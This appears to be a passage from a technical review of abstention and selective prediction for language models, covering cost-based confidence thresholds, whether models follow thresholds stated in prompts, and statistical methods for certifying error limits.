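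*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule without a penalty for wrong answers. Eight open models could answer trivia questions themselves or give up points to get an answer from a designated expert model, Qwen3-32B. When an outside program made the choice by comparing the expected scores of the two options, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices did. The program did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on the question, so the gain came from comparing the scores correctly rather than from identifying the hard questions.

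The penalty for a wrong answer can also depend on the kind of failure. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets penalties for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 3 for attempting an impossible one. If the only doubt is about safety, the robot acts when the instruction is at least 95% likely to be safe, refuses below 40% and otherwise asks. If the only doubt is whether the task is possible, those thresholds fall to 67% and 25%.

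In text-only tests on household instructions, Derner's rule had an average cost of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the costs. A version that relied only on agreement among ten samples was less robust. With two of the six model set-ups, it never carried out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote did not imply a high enough probability.

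### Limited review capacity

These thresholds are set as if a reviewer were always available. If the shop sends 200 answers a day for review and each takes four minutes to check, it needs 800 minutes of reviewers' time. With only 400 minutes, reviewers must either skip half the answers or rush every check. Either way, they catch a smaller share of the errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out.

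One solution is to raise r in the formulas until the number of answers between the thresholds matches the reviewers' capacity. For the employee who catches 90% of errors, raising r from 0.1 to 0.6 narrows the range from 0.32–0.95 to 0.72–0.76. The remaining range is close to t = 0.75, where a check is most useful because answering and declining are about equally good.

If the system cannot abstain and every unchecked answer goes out, reviewers should first check the answers with the lowest confidence scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that only the order of the scores matters in this case, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

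Both approaches assume that all errors are equally easy to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the risk of an error by how fixable and how serious the error is, then divide by the cost of review. They tested this formula on 720 answers, half of them with planted errors, and reviewed 20% of the answers. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as the full formula, but only about 43 of them could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 102 for the full formula. The researchers decided in advance which types of error counted as fixable, so real reviewers may gain less.

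Capacity also changes during the day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds overload reviewers at busy times and waste their time at quiet ones. Their method sends a post to review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it causes, and they estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The shop could similarly raise r as its queue grows.

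### When costs are unknown or vary by query

Few companies know what a wrong answer costs them, but they may not need an exact figure. Suppose a stricter threshold would release 600 of the assistant's answers, two of them wrong, for a score of 598 − 2L. Answering everything is then best when L is below 1.5, the current threshold is best when L is between 1.5 and about 13, and the stricter threshold is best when L is higher. A company that knows only that L is between 3 and 10 can therefore keep the current threshold.

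Reporting results over a range of penalties also lets readers apply their own costs. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), for example, graphs the avoidable cost of a decision rule at every possible price of review. Gupta recalculated the ticket results for 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, the chosen threshold cost less than either routing every ticket automatically or sending every ticket to a person. In the other two, a wrong routing cost the same as human sorting or only a third more, so abstaining could save little or nothing.

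A company that doesn't want to name a cost can instead limit the share of queries it withholds, or the error rate among the answers it gives. Either limit sets a threshold, which still implies a cost. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of t implies that a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) times the value of a right one, so 0.8 implies L = 4 and 0.95 implies L = 19. Checking whether the implied cost is plausible is a good test of a threshold chosen by other means.

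When costs vary by query, one threshold is too strict for some questions and too lenient for others. For example, Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with misstating how much weight a lift can carry. Chow's rule still applies if each query has its own cost, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). The shop might use L = 1 for delivery times, L = 3 for returns and L = 19 for whether a charger is safe with a particular laptop, which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95.

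Separate thresholds can also compensate for scores that are more accurate for some groups than for others, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed. But the system has to recognise what kind of query it has received. If a question is 90% likely to be about delivery and 10% likely to be about charger safety, the average penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8. The threshold should be about 0.74, much closer to the one for returns than to the 0.5 for delivery times.

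## Asking the model to apply the threshold itself

So far, software outside the model has compared each score with the threshold. The company could instead put the threshold in the prompt and tell the assistant to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. This takes one sentence, needs no labelled queries and works with models that provide only text. But the model then has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, compare that estimate with 75% and act on the result, and the company sees only the last step.

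When a rule outside the model applies the threshold, raising the threshold can never release more answers, because the answers and their scores stay the same. If the prompt tells the model to apply the threshold itself, raising it could release more answers, since changing one number in a prompt can change anything about the response.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in April 2026, propose such instructions mainly to fix benchmarks, since scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. That benchmark grades chat replies out of ten, and it may still score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

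Their remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule alongside the question. At t = 0.75, the added text tells the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%, and says that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At t = 0, the text tells the model never to abstain.

Telling models never to abstain can reverse their ranking. On SimpleQA with no rule stated, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini abstained on 2.6% and got 20.6% right. With the instruction, both models answered almost everything, and GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to abstaining rather than knowing less.

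### Four frontier models under a stated rule

In their main test, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as t rose. The table gives their average scores per question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The scores for the two higher penalties are those quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

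| Model | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated (t = 0.5) | L = 3, rule stated (t = 0.75) | L = 9, rule stated (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at L = 1. At the higher penalties, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means it answered at least 1.50 / 9 = 17% of the questions wrongly under a 90% confidence threshold.

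We can't tell from a negative score which step went wrong. A model could apply the rule perfectly to estimates that are too high. If it answers only when its estimate is at least 90%, but those answers are right 70% of the time, it loses an average of 9 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 2 points per answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check that doesn't depend on a stated threshold. The model answers the question twice, then reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the system abstains. The results below are for questions with no scoring rule, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

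| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score at L = 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right one, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it. When the models were told the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0, where abstaining is pointless and the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

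At L = 1, the check alone did better than the stated rule alone for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two. Using both gave the best scores, from 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. Stating the rule is therefore worthwhile, especially as it takes almost no extra computation, while the check needs a second full answer and a comparison.

### One formatting line against the threshold

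If a model abstains more after reading a scoring rule, it may be applying the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon tried to distinguish these two explanations. The main test used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They came from three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

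By Moon's definition, a model complies if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds t. Nobody can observe that probability directly. But if it doesn't depend on t, compliance has two consequences that anyone can check:

- Raising t never increases coverage.
- The model never answers a question at a higher threshold after declining it at a lower one.

A model that fails either check is not comparing a fixed estimate with the stated threshold. Passing both doesn't prove that it is, because a model could also pass by, for example, declining every question.

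Moon gave the models 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, a set that covers both well-known and obscure subjects. Each question came with Kalai and colleagues' rule, either alone or followed by one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the shares of questions on which the models abstained, with two larger models from a side test in the last two rows:

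| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | Rule and extra line, t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 76% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

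At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention. Without any scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but raising t also had little effect on models with more room. Four other open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising t added at most 3.4 points for any of them.

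The 12 checkpoints might also have estimated that nearly all their answers were less than 50% likely to be right, in which case abstaining at every threshold would be correct. With the extra line, their decisions were consistent enough for this to be possible. If so, their estimates were much too low. Moon made the same models answer every question, scored the answers with P(True) and corrected the scores. On average, 46% of the answers had corrected scores above 0.5, and 71% of those were right.

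Without the extra line, a fixed confidence estimate for each question cannot explain the models' decisions. Across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the average checkpoint declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one in 13.5% of cases. The final version of OLMo 3 did so in 40.1% of cases. Some of these reversals may be noise, and the number in the prompt may itself change a model's estimate. Either way, the operator cannot rely on the threshold.

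Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. At t = 0.75, the models abstained 24% of the time when the prompt stated the rule as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. They abstained 55% of the time when the prompt gave no threshold and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Moon also tried removing the need for self-assessment by showing the model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as the stated probability rises scores low even if the shift is centred on the threshold, but these shifts were also centred in the wrong place. The final version of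 OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 0.55 when t was 0.5, and at only 0.68 when t was 0.9.

Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.46, and Phi-4 reached 0.31, but both hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers. Comparing two numbers in a prompt is evidently easier than estimating one of them.

### The same threshold applied from outside

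The answers that Moon forced from the models also allow a direct comparison. The outside rule released an answer only if its corrected P(True) exceeded t. The other policy was the stated rule with the extra line. Both columns are averages over the 12 checkpoints, with the scores converted to the same scale as before:

| t | Coverage, instruction / outside | Accuracy of given answers, instruction / outside | Score per question, instruction / outside |
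|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / 0.01 |

The outside threshold worked as intended. As t rose, it released fewer answers, and a larger share of them were right. Its score advantage was clear at 0.5, where it held for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the difference could be chance, and at 0.9 changing a few grades per checkpoint would remove it. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing better which ones to answer. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) had no clear advantage over the models' own choices.

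These results also depend on having the right labels. Moon had corrected P(True) using labelled questions from the same two datasets as the test. When the correction came from TriviaQA alone and the test from PopQA, the outside rule at t = 0.75 answered 29% of the questions and scored below zero, about 0.28 points per question worse than the instruction. When the correction came from PopQA and the test from TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious but still beat the instruction at t = 0.5. A given P(True) seems to have meant a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA, so the TriviaQA correction overestimated that chance on PopQA, and the PopQA correction underestimated it on TriviaQA.

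Extra labels help less once there are a few hundred. In a separate test of the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the outside rule scored −0.042 with 100 labels, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. With no correction, it scored −0.887. A company that cannot label 200 of its own queries may do better with the instruction or the two-answer check than with an uncorrected score.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

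Moon's models barely responded to a threshold, but larger models seem to use some internal measure of confidence when deciding whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. They first recorded each model's confidence in its choice, then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, the earlier confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

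To test whether confidence affects abstention, they found a pattern in Gemma's activations that distinguished high confidence from low, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

Next they told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon reports from the same study that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. Of the four models, only DeepSeek weighted its own confidence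 and the stated threshold about equally.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can abstain when its confidence is low and still be little affected by the threshold in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models, multiple-choice questions and a prompt that told the model to rate its confidence silently before deciding, and any of these could explain the stronger response. Wording mattered in their tests too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions from Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

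A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can also choose poorly. When GPT-4o was free to abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. The study reports an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence on a separate set of questions, so applying a threshold to that confidence outside the model should have selected a much more accurate set of answers at the same coverage.

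### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training might get a model to apply the threshold if instructions alone don't. Moon fine-tuned the final OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, each shown with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer only when its corrected P(True) was above the stated threshold. It then answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%.

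Training on four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, with almost no reversals on individual questions. But at 0.75 the model scored no better than it would have by never answering.

When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. This weakness matters because the shop's prompt could easily contain a similar line.

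The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. With two training thresholds, its score at 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088, although this was a single run tested on 500 questions. Moon also cites Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties these models did better than an external threshold, whereas a single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted only weakly to it. A company whose costs rarely change might therefore do better to train for one fixed penalty than to teach a model to follow any threshold. But Che and colleagues (2026), also cited by Moon, found that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can produce a model that always abstains.

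### How far the small-model results extend

Moon's percentages probably don't apply to frontier models, because the 12 checkpoints tested are small and closely related, and they got at most 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. Kalai and colleagues' four models generally did abstain more at higher thresholds. Size seems to help even among open models. In three families, the larger version responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. With the rule alone, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at L = 3, compared with −0.80 for the 7B version.

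The frontier models responded to the threshold, but they also failed to follow it accurately. Kalai and colleagues did not vary the reply format, so their results cannot show how much of the abstention came from the rule's wording. An instruction can have a very large effect on a commercial model. One cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%, although that was exactly the change it was meant to produce. Newer models have since replaced all of those in both studies and may follow thresholds better. A company should test the model it uses with its own prompt.

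### What to report besides the abstention rate

An abstention rate tells a company how many users will go without an answer. It cannot show whether the model applied the threshold or whether it declined the right questions. Nor can good results on questions that nobody could answer, which is what AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests. A model might recognise all of those and still ignore a threshold on ordinary questions. Moon recommends reporting three quantities together:

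1. **How often the model abstains.** The report should include the exact prompt and the rule for counting abstentions. With the scoring rule alone, 12.7% of replies in Moon's test declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without doing so. A search for "I don't know" at the start of each reply would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.
2. **Whether its decisions follow the threshold.** This requires the same questions at several thresholds, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Besides the change in coverage, the tester should count the questions that the model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one.
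3. **Which questions it answers.** The tester compares the model's choices with those of an outside score that releases the same number of answers. To grade the questions that the model declined, the tester can ask them again with an instruction never to abstain, though the model may not give the answer it would otherwise have withheld.

Suppose the shop replaces the invented assistant's outside threshold with an instruction to answer only when more than 80% confident. The assistant again answers 800 of the 1,000 test queries, so its abstention rate is unchanged, but 40 of those answers are wrong, compared with 16 under the outside threshold. The selective error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. When the instruction raises the threshold to 95%, the assistant still answers 790 queries, including 60 that it declined at 80%. The shop should go back to the outside threshold. It can keep the instruction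 as well, since Kalai and colleagues got their best results from combining a stated rule with an outside check, but it must then reset the outside threshold using answers produced with the new prompt.

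## Setting a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit

Suppose the company wants to answer as many queries as possible while keeping the selective error rate at or below 5%. It could try many thresholds on the labelled queries and, among those with an observed error rate of at most 5%, choose the one with the highest coverage. However, the error rate at that threshold will often exceed 5% on new queries.

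### Why the best-looking threshold fails

Suppose a threshold slightly below 0.8 would release 870 of the invented assistant's 1,000 answers, 43 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 4.9%, just under the limit, but the true rate could easily be 5.5% or 6%, since another 1,000 queries would have produced a different number of errors. Because the company lowers the threshold until the observed rate almost reaches the limit, it leaves almost no margin for sampling error.

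The more thresholds a company tries, the more likely it is that one with a true error rate above the limit will pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 5% and a threshold releases 800 answers with a true error rate of 6%. There is still about a 13% chance that 40 or fewer of those answers are wrong, which would put the observed error rate at or below 5%. A rule that picks the loosest passing threshold favours the unsafe ones that passed by luck.

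Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often the error rate exceeds the limit despite the chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 labelled examples and a 5% limit, this happened in 49% to 73% of trials. With real programs that detect faulty machines by their sound or spot AI-generated images, it happened in up to 68% of random splits of the data.

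### Certifying a threshold

The remedy is to compare the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. The bound is higher than the observed rate, by enough that the true rate rarely exceeds it. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply this to language models with any confidence score:

1. Choose the limit α, the error allowance δ and a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the graded answers. The allowance is the accepted chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit.
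2. For each candidate, count the calibration answers it would release (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on each candidate's error rate, using an allowance of γ = δ / K.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is at most α, choose the one with the highest coverage. If there are none, report that no threshold qualifies.

By their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, this procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true selective error rate is at most α. The probability is over random draws of the calibration set. The limit applies to the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a single week can still exceed it.

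There are two common bounds:

- Hoeffding: k / n + √( ln(1/γ) / (2n) )
- Clopper-Pearson: the error rate p at which the chance of k or fewer errors in n answers is exactly γ

Software usually computes the Clopper-Pearson bound as the 1 − γ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The bound uses the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers, so it can't handle partial credit. Hoeffding's formula can, because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, but that generality also makes it looser.

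The proof starts with a single threshold fixed in advance. Each released answer is wrong with the same probability, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Either bound then falls below the true error rate with probability at most γ. With K thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low is at most K × γ = δ. If none is too low, every threshold that passes keeps the true error rate within the limit, so the company can choose any of them.

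### The assistant's threshold under both bounds

For the assistant, take a 5% limit, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 20 candidates, so that γ = 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The threshold of 0.8 released 800 answers, 16 of them wrong. Hoeffding's bound is:

16 / 800 + √( ln(400) / 1,600 ) = 0.020 + 0.061 = 8.1%

The Clopper-Pearson bound is 3.8%, because at a true error rate of 3.8% the chance of 16 or fewer errors in 800 answers is 0.0025. The threshold therefore passes under Clopper-Pearson but not under Hoeffding. The table shows five of the 20 candidate thresholds; the other 15 are stricter. The last column gives the result without dividing δ by 20.

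| Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Clopper-Pearson, δ not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| 840 | 30 | 3.6% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 870 | 43 | 4.9% | 10.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 11.3% |

The company should choose the threshold that releases 800 answers. That threshold would have passed under the Clopper-Pearson bound with up to 23 errors, but it would have failed under the Hoeffding bound even with none, because the Hoeffding margin alone is 6.1 percentage points, which exceeds the 5% limit. At an observed error rate of 2%, the company would need about 3,300 released answers to certify that limit with Hoeffding.

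The certificate is valid only if the company listed 0.8 as a candidate before it graded these answers. If it chose 0.8 by looking at the same 1,000 queries, it needs to grade answers to new queries.

### Results for seven models

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, all now old, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA. Their score was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured it on the other. These are the Clopper-Pearson results for a 5% limit, averaged over the splits that returned a threshold:

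| Model | CommonsenseQA: error rate | Coverage | Splits with no threshold | TriviaQA: error rate | Coverage | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 18% | 34 | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% | 57% | 0 | 3.7% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.4% | 66% | 0 | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 39% | 0 | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 4.3% | 66% | 0 | 3.9% | 67% | 0 |
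| Vicuna-7B | – | – | 100 | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.5% | 4% | 86 | 3.7% | 57% | 0 |

Without a threshold, the models' error rates ran from 17% to 41% on CommonsenseQA and from 9% to 17% on TriviaQA. Most of the models could meet a limit much lower than these rates by answering between a third and three quarters of the questions. The Hoeffding bound was far less useful than Clopper-Pearson at this limit, and on TriviaQA it gave no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. At a 10% limit, where both bounds usually gave a threshold, using Clopper-Pearson kept between 3 and 14 percentage points more of the answers.

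Two of the averages are above 5%, and they come from the few splits that returned a threshold, 14 for Vicuna-13B and one for Vicuna-7B. The theorem limits the chance of getting a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, counted over all calibration sets, including those that return no threshold. When nearly every set returns none, the few that do return one probably did so by luck, and their thresholds are less trustworthy than the stated confidence suggests.

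Averages are also a weak test of a 95% guarantee, because they don't show how many splits exceeded the limit. At a 10% limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about one split in eight would have exceeded 10%. Some of these overruns come from chance variation in the test halves, but the paper gives no value of δ for the experiments, so there is no stated allowance to compare them with.

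### A correction missing from the printed algorithm

The theorem divides δ among candidate thresholds fixed in advance. The paper's algorithm instead treats every confidence score in the calibration set as a candidate and computes each bound with the full δ. The theorem doesn't cover this algorithm, which apparently produced the results above.

Dong and Shinnou justify the change by calling it fixed-sequence testing, which allows the whole of δ for each test. But fixed-sequence testing, as *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes it, tests the candidates in an order chosen beforehand and stops at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm continues after a failure and returns the loosest threshold that passes anywhere in the list.

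The procedure can test each candidate at the full allowance δ because it stops at the first failure. It can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe candidate in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. If it continued after failures, each later unsafe candidate would have another chance to pass by luck.

The printed algorithm begins with the single most confident answer, so adding a stopping rule would not be enough. Even if that answer is correct, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is 95%, and the procedure would stop there and return nothing. Certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes 59 released answers even when none are wrong. The procedure therefore has to begin at a threshold that will probably release well over 59 answers.

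Suppose the company had decided in advance to start with the threshold that released 600 answers and loosen it step by step. The last column of the assistant's table gives bounds of 1.0%, 3.0%, 4.8% and 6.3%. The first three thresholds would pass and testing would stop at the fourth, so the company would certify the third, which releases 840 answers, 40 more than under the divided allowance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a similar procedure, in which a threshold qualifies only if every stricter one does too.

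Companies that want to use the observed scores as candidate thresholds can divide δ by the number of scores, as Zhou and Wang do. With 1,000 scores, the assistant's bound at 800 answers rises to 4.7%, which is still below the limit. Dividing δ is conservative because neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same answers, so their bounds tend to be wrong together. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes a bootstrap method that accounts for this overlap and can give much tighter bounds.

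In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose the loosest passing threshold from 100 candidates. They allowed each candidate a 5% chance of breaking the error limit, without correcting for the number tested. On science questions, three small models broke the limit in 9% to 11% of splits. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration sets, of about 586 questions. But the Clopper-Pearson bound for a single fixed threshold is valid at any sample size, so the missing correction is a more likely cause, together with chance variation in the test halves. When the researchers halved the 5% allowance for Qwen3-4B, the share of splits in which it broke the limit fell from 11.0% to 5.4%.

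### Guarantees with high probability and on average

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk, which finds a threshold by binary search. It starts with a threshold in the middle of the sorted scores. At each step, it loosens the threshold if the exact binomial bound on the error rate is below the limit and tightens it otherwise. With 1,000 labels the search takes ten steps, so each bound gets a tenth of δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the procedure certified a 1% error limit with 99.9% confidence while the model still answered 79% of the test images.

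Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that binary search works reliably only if a looser threshold always means a higher error rate. The selective error rate can instead fall as the threshold loosens. Among the ten scored answers used earlier to compare confidence scores, it fell from 33% to 17% as coverage rose from 30% to 60%. The search can therefore miss a good threshold and finish on one whose bound is above the limit. The reported bound still holds, so the company should check that it is within the limit before using the threshold.

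*Learn then Test* gives a general framework, of which Dong and Shinnou's corrected procedure is a special case. It tests, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit, and the setting passes if the test rejects that hypothesis. If the assistant's true rate were 5%, 16 or fewer errors in 800 answers would occur about once in 100,000 samples, so the setting passes even at an allowance of 0.0025. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings that pass are within the limit. The framework also handles several limits at once, or settings with more than one threshold.

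Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. It keeps the expected loss at or below α, averaged over calibration sets as well as future queries, so one company's threshold can be over the limit if another's is under it. It also requires a loss that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The selective error rate doesn't meet that condition, but the number of wrong answers as a share of all queries does. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use that share for conformal abstention, in which a model abstains when too few of its sampled answers agree. With N calibration queries, their basic rule picks the loosest threshold for which:

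(wrong answers given + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

Of the assistant's five candidate thresholds in the table, this rule picks the one that releases 870 answers, since (43 + 1) / 1,001 = 4.4%. But this measure counts wrong answers as a share of all queries, so a system that answers 10% of its queries and gets half of those answers wrong has an error rate of only 5%.

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
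| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective error rate | With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate is no higher than the bound reported |
| *Learn then Test* | Any chosen error measure with a valid test | With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting returned is within the limit |
| Dong and Shinnou's theorem | Selective error rate | With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold returned is within the limit, or there is none |
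| Conformal risk control | A loss that never rises with a stricter threshold | The average over calibration sets is within the limit |
| Conformal abstention, basic rule | Wrong answers as a share of all queries | The average over calibration sets is within the limit |

A rule that keeps the error rate within a limit on average can still exceed it nearly half the time. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, had Claude Sonnet 5 extract 13,859 items, such as prices, from the text of 800 receipts, and 49% were right. With a 10% limit, a rule of this kind released 31.8% of the items at a mean error rate of 9.6%, but it exceeded the limit in 19 of 40 random splits. A procedure based on *Learn then Test*, with a simpler score, released 17.1% at a mean error rate of 6.8% and exceeded the limit in one split. A company that will calibrate only once should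 use the second kind of procedure, even though it releases fewer items.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions of conformal abstention with high-probability guarantees. Related methods remove individual claims from a long answer instead of withholding the whole answer.

### When the calibration set misleads

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration queries and future queries come from the same source. Dong and Shinnou list only this assumption, but their proof also treats the answers as independent. Answers from the same conversation or document often fail together, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Gurram's receipt items carried about as much information as half as many independent items would. If the same were true of the assistant's 800 answers, the company should calculate the bound as if it had seen 8 errors in 400.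 The bound would then be 4.9%, barely under the limit.

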